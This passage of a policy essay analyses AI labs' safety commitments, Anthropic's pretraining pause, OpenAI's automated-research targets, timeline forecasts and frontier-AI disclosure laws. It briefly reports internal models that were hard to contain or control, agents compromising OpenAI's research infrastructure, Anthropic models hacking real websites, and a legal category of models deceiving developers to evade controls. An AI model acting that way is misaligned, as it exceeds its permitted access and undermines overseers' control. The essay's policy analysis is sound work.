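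Anthropic's decision applied earlier in a model's development, to pretraining, which is the first and largest stage of training. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

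Anthropic paused nine months after it abandoned its implied promise to do so. Karnofsky could take this as evidence that a flexible policy leaves room for caution, although Amodei presented the delay as voluntary and did not say that a model had crossed a published threshold. The policy may have contributed indirectly, through the staff who worked on it and the habits it created. Its formal rules also appear to still operate. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic activated part of the policy shortly before it sold shares to the public on 19 November.

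Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* models the training delay and estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Both can be right, because the other labs keep going during the delay. Anthropic could lose much of its lead with little change in when somebody builds a dangerous system.

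In theory, the announcement could have a larger effect than the delay itself by giving rivals a reason to slow down too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Wanting to do so is easier than accepting a six-week delay, and a week after Amodei's essay it was too soon to know whether any rival would match the delay.

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants governments to block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This would turn the if-then commitment of 2023 into a rule for every company. It would remove Anthropic's reason for abandoning the commitment, but the grey zone would remain because a regulator would also have to decide when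 a model had crossed a threshold.

### What the staff thought

On 24 November, six days before Amodei's essay, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, and others thought training should stop.

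The employees' claim doesn't directly conflict with Anthropic's August rating of "low". The rating covered models as Anthropic was using them on 15 July, with its safeguards in place. The employees were talking about newer models and what would happen if the public could use them. The rating also covered only catastrophes, and a model can be unfit for release without threatening a catastrophe. The phrase "many employees" also leaves unclear what share of the staff agrees.

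But the gap reveals a weakness in periodic reports when models improve this fast. Anthropic published its last one on 14 August, so the next could come as late as mid-February 2027. Until then, outsiders who want to know about its strongest models have to rely partly on anonymous remarks, much as traders turned to other officials' speeches when Warsh went quiet. Anthropic's policy does provide for an earlier update on a riskier internal model, but the 30-day period begins only when Anthropic decides that the model is significantly riskier. Karnofsky's old problem could return in a milder form, because the company would again be at a disadvantage if it reached an unwelcome conclusion promptly.

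## Published dates for automated AI research

Risk reports describe models that labs have already built. Several publishers have also published dates for a future AI system that can do an AI researcher's job. Such a system could help design its successor, which could help design the next. This process, called recursive self-improvement, might leave governments and rival labs little time to react.

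OpenAI has set target dates for automating AI research, and it has the staff, computers and money to try to meet them. The AI Futures Project can only forecast when this will happen. The profile *AI Futures Project* describes a nonprofit with a small research staff, funded entirely by grants and donations. Readers can easily put OpenAI's targets and the project's forecasts on the same timeline despite this difference.

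### OpenAI's two targets

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would have an AI as useful as a research intern by September 2026 and a stronger AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that OpenAI had made such a system its "North Star" and was combining its work on reasoning, agents and interpretability to build one.

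On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI defined a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take an experienced person a few days.

Most of the evidence concerned how much researchers used AI. By mid-August the median user in the research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that runtime doesn't measure discoveries or productivity. An agent that makes no progress for six hours adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours fixing a serious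 bug.

Some of the more mundane evidence is more persuasive. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that its computing power had grown a lot too.

In November OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*, estimated how often agents finished a research task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

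| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents therefore did better in October on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. The success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers stopped assigning jobs that agents do badly, and it would understate the improvement if researchers moved on to harder jobs of the same length. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

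### Checking the first target

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for choosing the goal, defining it and measuring the result itself. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify which tasks count, how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have, all of which an outside evaluator would need to know.

The amount of help the agents received matters a great deal. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours. That may be fair, since interns are expected to need some help. But in March, Heaven had described the goal as an "autonomous" research intern, and by September the definition included "under human direction". The two descriptions may fit the same system, since an autonomous worker can still take direction, but the September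 wording is easier to satisfy.

OpenAI also defined an intern by tasks that take a few days, while the longest tasks it discusses in the text of the September report take a person four to eight hours. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, gives a rough idea of the gap. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents, working unaided, completed slightly under half of the tasks of two to four hours, so their time horizon on this work was probably no more than about three hours. Reaching three eight-hour days would take three more doublings, or 21 months at seven months each. *METR Time Horizons*, a later analysis, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, which would shorten this to 11 months.

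OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's, so these numbers are only rough evidence of whether OpenAI met its target. They suggest that it did only if "can carry out" allows for human help or for failing more than half the time.

OpenAI could have set a better test in October 2025 by giving an outside evaluator a sealed list of research tasks, a pass mark, and the results of some human interns for comparison. It could still do this for March 2028. OpenAI says it favours a legal requirement for AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and it plans to keep reporting even without one. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's November report gave no date for another update.

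### How the authors of *AI 2027* moved their dates

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of human experts, during 2027. The story has two endings, one in which the leading lab slows down and one in which it races. They said their goal was predictive accuracy and that the story was not a recommendation.

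*AI 2027* included many numbers that people could check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the events the story sets in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July they raised the figure to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic gives a range of roughly August 2027 to December 2028.

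These authors also graded their own predictions, but they published enough detail for others to dispute the grade. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data center construction. The authors themselves estimated that uplift (how much AI speeds up people's work) had reached only 17% of what they had predicted. One author replied that AI companies' revenue, first graded at 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded it.

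Meanwhile, the forecasts had moved later and then earlier again. When *AI 2027* came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, had a median forecast of 2028 for the whole intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself. By December 2025, his median for an earlier step, the automation of programming, was late 2029, based on a model that extrapolated METR's time horizons. In April 2026, he moved that median to mid-2028.

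In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long an AI's time horizon would need to be before a lab could do without its programmers, and forecasters disagree about whether growth in time horizons will speed up. Lifland and his colleagues added evidence on uplift and AI companies' revenue, and their dates became slightly earlier.

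METR's report on Anthropic then moved the dates much further. METR estimated that progress there had roughly doubled in speed and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. They now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

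Others who followed the same news kept later dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such a system in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in late November.

| Published | Who | Event | Estimate |
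|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | Most likely year 2027, median 2028 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher, working under human supervision | Target of March 2028, no probability |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder: a lab would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for programming | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
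| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher: a lab would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | "Likely" in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
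| November 2026 | Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Erdil | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

OpenAI's 2028 system would work under human supervision, which is less demanding than replacing every human researcher. The AI Futures Project therefore expects a stronger system earlier than OpenAI's target date for a weaker one. OpenAI knows more about its own models, but its later date is weak evidence against 2027. Altman chose the date in October 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured, and a company that expects to beat a target has little reason to set an earlier one.

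Erdil's two numbers fit someone who thinks AI might take off very soon and will otherwise take much longer. Forecasts can also differ because people disagree about what follows automated research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that METR measured only how far AI speeds up AI research. People who forecast distant dates usually argue that beating experts in every other field would also take data from outside the labs, which might be slow to collect. They could accept everything in METR's report and still expect superintelligence much later.

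### How "2027" outlived the forecast

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the authors' most likely year, or mode, and their medians were later. A forecaster might give 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 15% and 2029 10%, and spread the other 45% over later years. The mode would be 2027, even though the forecaster sees an 80% chance of a different year, and the median would be 2029.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explained the scenario's date on the day of publication in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, but they kept 2027 partly because it was still his most likely year and partly "because it would be annoying to change". Other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", or roughly a one-in-five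 case.

Far more people must have seen the title than that explanation. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that they did not know exactly when such AI would arrive and that their median forecasts had been somewhat later than 2027.

A year later they titled their update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Someone who read only the two titles could think that the forecast had barely changed in 19 months. A Chinese report on the update, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), said in its headline that a superhuman AI researcher might arrive next year. That is fair to the update, although the headline was too short to include the condition that nobody deliberately slows down.

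Even careful readers reduce these forecasts to a single year. Tadepalli correctly reports the 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028 and then writes, "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027". But a forecaster who gives it a 35% chance thinks it probably won't happen by then. Australians similarly remembered the 2024 date in the Reserve Bank's rate guidance and forgot the conditions, though the bank could at least decide when to raise its rate. The AI Futures Project doesn't control when superintelligence arrives, so readers are wrong to treat 2027 as its promise.

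### How much evidence the forecasters share

An official following the news in November 2026 could have counted half a dozen prominent people who had suddenly moved their dates earlier. Mowshowitz describes many of these changes as responses to the METR report. He thought the direction was right but worried that some people were overreacting, and he asked why they had needed METR to convince them of what the labs had been saying for months.

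The METR report covers one company, Anthropic, where METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. Bot Mutiny notes that the estimated acceleration in benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on analysis choices. The estimate was lower when METR counted every developer's models. METR suggested that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or that the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration never happened. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw it remained very unsure.

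Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much of a speedup in researchers' labour the report would imply. AI progress comes from more computing power for training and from better algorithms. If each normally contributes about half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the overall pace means tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement. Cotra uses two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Better algorithms depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If those matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra raises the estimate for labour to about ten times.

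Anthropic's staff had reported a speedup of about twelve times, which Cotra thought matched METR's estimate surprisingly well. Tadepalli says those reports came from informal polls in which staff chose emoji on Slack. The match is also less impressive than one between separate sources, because METR's estimate and the polls both come from inside Anthropic. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report and did not see the unredacted version. Cotra thanks Ryan Greenblatt for help with the analysis, along with Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both helped write the AI Futures Project's update.

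The update uses several methods, most of which give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. One extrapolates staff members' reports of their own speedup. Another extrapolates Anthropic's published graph of how many research tasks it had automated. A third runs the project's existing model and keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. A serious error in Anthropic's data would move most of the dates in the same direction. As in the Morris–Shin model with correlated signals, extra forecasts add little when they share the same errors.

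Before this, many forecasters had relied on METR's time horizons, including the AI Futures Project in its original model and Redwood Research in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), which concluded that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably take a breakthrough that broke the trend. *METR Time Horizons* used newer figures from the same series and suggested a median of three years to human-level AI. Forecasters who share evidence can still disagree, but when they agree, the shared evidence gives readers less reason to treat that agreement as a sign that they are right.

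Forecasters also read one another's work. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's April update, another forecaster compared his medians with the update's, then rechecked his own numbers and corrected himself. This probably improves each person's forecast, but it leaves the public with fewer independent forecasts.

Tadepalli's dissent adds evidence from a second lab. OpenAI had asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI rather than return to an older model, GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a labour speedup of only about 1.3 times. On the same assumptions, a sevenfold speedup would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, which he finds hard to believe.

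The comparison isn't quite fair, since the question left out whatever GPT-5.2 had already contributed, but the gap between 1.3 and 7 is too large to ignore. Tadepalli also argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments as they became more productive. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the normal growth rate of that computing power would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation, but had not ruled out faster growth in computing power for experiments.

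Tadepalli calls people's changes of mind "suspiciously asymmetric". This criticism only partly applies to the AI Futures Project, which moved its dates later when progress looked slow in 2025. Readers would learn more from a second investigation like METR's, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, than from another set of extrapolations from Anthropic's figures.

### Effects on officials, investors and rivals

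*AI 2027* reached senior officials. In May 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The interview is good evidence that he took the subject seriously, but not that the scenario changed any policy. The AI Futures Project also uses its scenarios to run exercises for people in public policy, but this doesn't show that the scenarios influenced policy either.

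Cotra reports that Anthropic gave investors a related forecast in the filing for its stock offering, which said the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Nobody has shown that this forecast changed the price investors paid for the shares, and they had many other reasons to buy or avoid them.

There is even less evidence about rival labs. No lab appears to have said that it sped up because of *AI 2027* or OpenAI's targets. Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay 25 days after METR's report. Any connection to the report or the forecasts based on it is a guess, because he said only that no incident had prompted the delay.

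The best-documented effect is on OpenAI itself, which reorganised much of its research around its goal. But it might have done the same if the goal had been secret, and Heaven's account doesn't separate the effect of having a date from the effect of announcing one.

### Do the dates feed the race?

Publishing a date for automated AI research could bring it closer in several ways. Ambitious researchers may join the lab that seems nearest to the goal, and investors may pay for more computers. A rival that believes the goal is near has more to gain from a small lead, as in the models of races between labs. OpenAI can also fulfil its own prediction directly, and it would be embarrassed to miss the March 2028 date it announced.

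Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they hoped to start a broad conversation "about where we're headed and how to steer toward positive futures". In November 2026 the project called more specifically for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, arguing that labs were not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. Few people will prepare for a danger they expect decades from now, so a warning has to include a rough date.

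This reply is fairly convincing for labs. *AI 2027* points out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted human-level AI within five years, so they had little to learn from a nonprofit's forecast that it might be close. Legislators and the public knew much less and had more to learn. The reply is less convincing for investors, who can respond to a vivid warning by funding the labs without worrying much about the danger it describes.

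Governments also need to prepare for more than one possible arrival year. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence cannot arrive in 2027, or if it assumes superintelligence will arrive that year and includes no fallback. A government that used all its political capital on emergency measures for 2027 would be in a weak position in 2029. It needs the forecast's whole probability distribution, but people forget that part first.

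A warning that works may make its author look foolish. The project's forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments do slow AI down and there is no superhuman AI researcher by the start of 2028, supporters will say the warning succeeded and critics will call it a false alarm, with no proof either way. The project could reduce this problem by stating which measurements it expects by mid-2027 if it is correct, as it did for 2025.

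OpenAI has called for public debate about whether to pursue rapid self-improvement at all, while reporting strong progress towards it. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post at the same time calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. If OpenAI slows down as he advises and misses March 2028, some readers will think it broke a promise, even though the date was only a target.

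Rivals also cannot assume that the date has moved whenever OpenAI restricts a model. In July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it put extra security restrictions on one class of model, Astra. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra fell by 59% the following week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

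## Disclosure laws and official risk reports

OpenAI can decide whether and when to publish its next report on automated research, but the law requires some other documents. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. New York and Illinois will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. Most of the required documents describe existing models. The EU's code also requires a lab to estimate when it will build a more dangerous one, but the lab sends that estimate to officials and may not have to publish it.

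### What labs must write

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

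The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the frameworks and model reports required by New York and California identical. New York's wording is slightly stricter, though, because a lab must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject.

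Illinois passed its law, SB 315, in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies yearly independent audits as the biggest difference from the other two states' laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that labs must provide their summaries in a machine-readable format. A factsheet from Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, lists the deadlines and fines.

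In the EU, the AI Act imposes the legal duties, and companies can sign a voluntary code to show how they meet them. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out signatories' obligations to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

| Law | Framework | Risk assessment | Incident report | Forecast of future capability |
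|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public | Public summary with each new model; confidential summaries on internal use | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Public, "in detail" | As in California | Within 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly outside audit of compliance from 2028 | Machine-readable summary with each new model | Within 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | None known |
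| EU Code of Practice | Full text to the AI Office | Full report to the AI Office on each model, usually by its release | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Estimated dates for higher risk tiers; a six-month outlook |

In California, each lab sets its own thresholds and safeguards in a published framework, and the state can fine it for not following them. The fines make a framework more binding than a voluntary policy, but they also give labs a reason to promise less. A lab can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could weaken a threshold just before a model crosses it, and the public might not learn why until a month later.

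California and New York require labs to report only a narrow set of incidents. The theft of a model or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. The only other reportable incidents are catastrophes and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. These definitions probably would not have covered the three incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked real websites. The EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt, and gives a lab five days to report one.

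### A forecast for the AI Office

The EU code's forecasting clause applies to each risk for which a lab has defined tiers, which are levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. The lab's framework must include "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the lab must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025) published a sample framework for labs to copy, with a section for these estimates.

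A probability distribution would avoid much of the trouble single dates have caused. If a lab gave a 20% chance of reaching the next cybersecurity tier by June 2027 and a 70% chance by December, officials could plan for both cases and score the forecast later. But the code doesn't limit how wide a range can be, so a lab could write "between 2027 and 2035" and give the AI Office almost no information.

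Labs must also describe in their model reports, at a high level, how they intend to develop a model over the next six months and how later models may differ in their abilities and behaviour. They must list the foreseeable conditions under which their case for the model's safety would no longer hold. Under the code, officials will understand information about future plans as "subject to change". This protection is sensible, because the Reserve Bank of Australia suffered when people mistook its forecast for a promise.

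Under the code, a lab deciding whether a risk is acceptable must leave a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in its assessments, and the code gives "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example. A lab whose models keep turning out more capable than it expected should therefore leave a wider margin.

A provision that lets labs base their estimates on "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers" could improve every lab's estimate and still leave the AI Office knowing less. Suppose five labs have independent estimates, each with an error variance of 1. If the office averages them, the variance falls to 0.2. Now suppose each lab first moves its estimate halfway towards a shared industry forecast, which has an independent error with a variance of 1. Each lab's variance falls to 0.5, but the variance of the office's average rises to 0.3,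 because averaging can't remove an error that all five labs share. Traders in Ehrmann and colleagues' paper lost information from market prices in a similar way. The office could avoid the problem by asking each lab for the estimate it held before it saw the shared forecast.

The AI Office gets the whole framework within five business days. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce risks, and labs can remove sensitive commercial information from it. The date when a lab expects its next leap in ability is commercially sensitive, so rivals may never see it. In models of races between labs, this secrecy could be good, because competitors could use the date to infer how far ahead the lab is. But it also prevents outsiders from checking how accurate these forecasts are. The office could publish a combined distribution of all the signatories' forecasts, or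 release old forecasts after a year or two.

Signatories also meet the AI Office in a taskforce. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the taskforce discussed supplementing pre-release tests with evidence of how people use models. Such evidence might also improve the timelines, since the code requires labs to make their best efforts to gather data for them after a model is on the market.

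### Reports that only officials see

Under SB 53, a large developer must summarise "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of its models for California's Office of Emergency Services. It must do so every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses. In New York, a developer needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule.

The clause covers "any" assessments but sets no minimum number. A lab can't ignore risks from internal use, because it must describe in its framework how it assesses them and must follow that framework. But if the framework calls for one assessment a year, the lab may have little new to summarise each quarter.

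The California Legislature's analysis *SB 53* (2025) records late amendments that made the assessments of internal use confidential and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators explained in the final text that the confidential documents might contain information that could threaten public safety. New York made a similar cut to its fines, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

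| Law | Audience | Permitted redactions | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal use | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal compliance, with a justification | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services for incidents and internal use | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
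| Illinois, SB 315 | The public; the state's emergency agency and attorney general for incidents | Allowed, but the lab keeps the full text for five years | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office; the public for summaries where necessary | In model reports to the AI Office, only what national security law requires; in public summaries, sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken safeguards | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025 |

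The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate. In the EU, the Commission could enforce the rules only from August 2026, a year after they began to apply, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The American fines are much smaller than the maximum EU fine, which is $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

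Confidential filing lets officials learn about a lab's strongest models without showing rivals who is ahead. It reduces danger only if the officials can act on what they learn. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop or delay a model. It lets the office pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but does not list the summaries on internal use among the documents it can pass on. An official who read an alarming summary might not know who else could see it. New York's law is better on this point because its office can send summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general.

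From January 2027, California's office must publish an aggregated, anonymised yearly report on incidents, but it doesn't have to publish anything about the summaries on internal use. In November, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that their strongest internal models seemed too unsafe to release. California's confidential files were an obvious place to look for the companies' own assessments, but the public can't read them, and the law requires no report that would show outsiders whether officials acted on them.

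The EU code has almost the opposite gap. Its model reports are due when a lab puts a model on the market, so a powerful system used only inside the company might appear only in the outlook for later models. California and EU officials could each have only part of the evidence about the same lab.

Employees can sometimes fill such gaps. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger to the attorney general or federal authorities. It also requires an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates for the person who complained, and quarterly reports to officers and directors. Illinois requires a similar channel, with monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, though Davis Wright Tremaine credits it with going further than California. New York's law doesn't protect whistleblowers.

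### The first filings and Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic said it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, and keep its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice.

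The two documents soon diverged. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Two months later, as Williams and Freund point out, version 3.0 of the voluntary policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations without explanation. Someone who read only the voluntary policy could wrongly conclude that Anthropic no longer managed those risks, but the compliance framework leaves out the safety goals and the recommendations for the rest of the industry.

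The split does make it clearer which commitments a state can enforce. Under SB 53, California can fine a lab for failing to follow its published "frontier AI framework". Anthropic has named one of its two documents as that framework, but its implied promise to pause was in the other. In December, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that labs' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". In February, it abandoned the implied promise, though it did so openly and gave reasons. A lab can therefore comply fully with SB 53 while dropping the commitment that outsiders cared about most.

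On balance, the separate document probably helps lawyers and regulators more than it helps rivals or the public. A rival trying to predict what Anthropic will do must read both documents and work out which one matters in each case. Anthropic could remove most of this difficulty with a short table listing each promise, its source and whether a regulator can enforce it. It could also make the text easier to download and copy from, since readers had trouble doing either when Anthropic first posted the framework.

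The public may already see much of what officials receive about Anthropic. Williams and Freund think its Risk Reports are broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the EU code require labs to tell officials. But Anthropic publishes those reports by choice. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law requiring every leading developer to publish regular risk reports, which it says California and New York don't require.

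Labs are still hard to compare. California now requires all of them to cover the same ten subjects, but each can use its own scale, so a "High" rating at OpenAI needn't match any particular level at Google DeepMind. Illinois's auditors will check whether each lab complies with the law, but that won't by itself produce a common scale. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared companies' policies using the EU code as a common standard. It covered eight companies but listed frameworks for only five, and it came out in November 2025, before the first SB 53 filings. Repeating the comparison with the legal filings would show whether SB 53 has made labs' policies more alike.

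### Candour and the risk of a lawsuit

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The ban isn't limited to documents that the law requires, so it could cover Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports, a blog post or a confidential summary. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. New York's ban has the same wording. In both states, the fines apply only to developers above the revenue threshold, so a smaller developer that misled the public about a dangerous model would break the law but face no fine under it.

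Such a ban could make labs more honest. If investigators can compare a public report with staff members' emails, managers have a reason to keep the two consistent. Anthropic itself has argued that the law should explicitly prohibit lying about compliance with a safety framework.

The ban could also make reports vaguer. Suppose a lab's experts think there is a 40% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If the lab publishes "about 10%", the experts' emails will show that it misled people. If it publishes "low", its lawyers can dispute what the word meant. The lab might honestly publish 40%, but this would invite awkward questions that it could avoid by publishing "low". Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" would also be hard to call false, although it was less informative than the company's private estimate.

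Regulators could reduce this temptation by requiring every lab to use the same numerical scale. The EU code instead lets labs estimate a risk with a label such as "moderate", provided they also justify their conclusions. Courts could help by applying the good-faith defence generously to a lab that publishes a probability and its reasoning, even if an outcome it called unlikely then happens. Otherwise, labs that publish more detail give their critics more to use against them.

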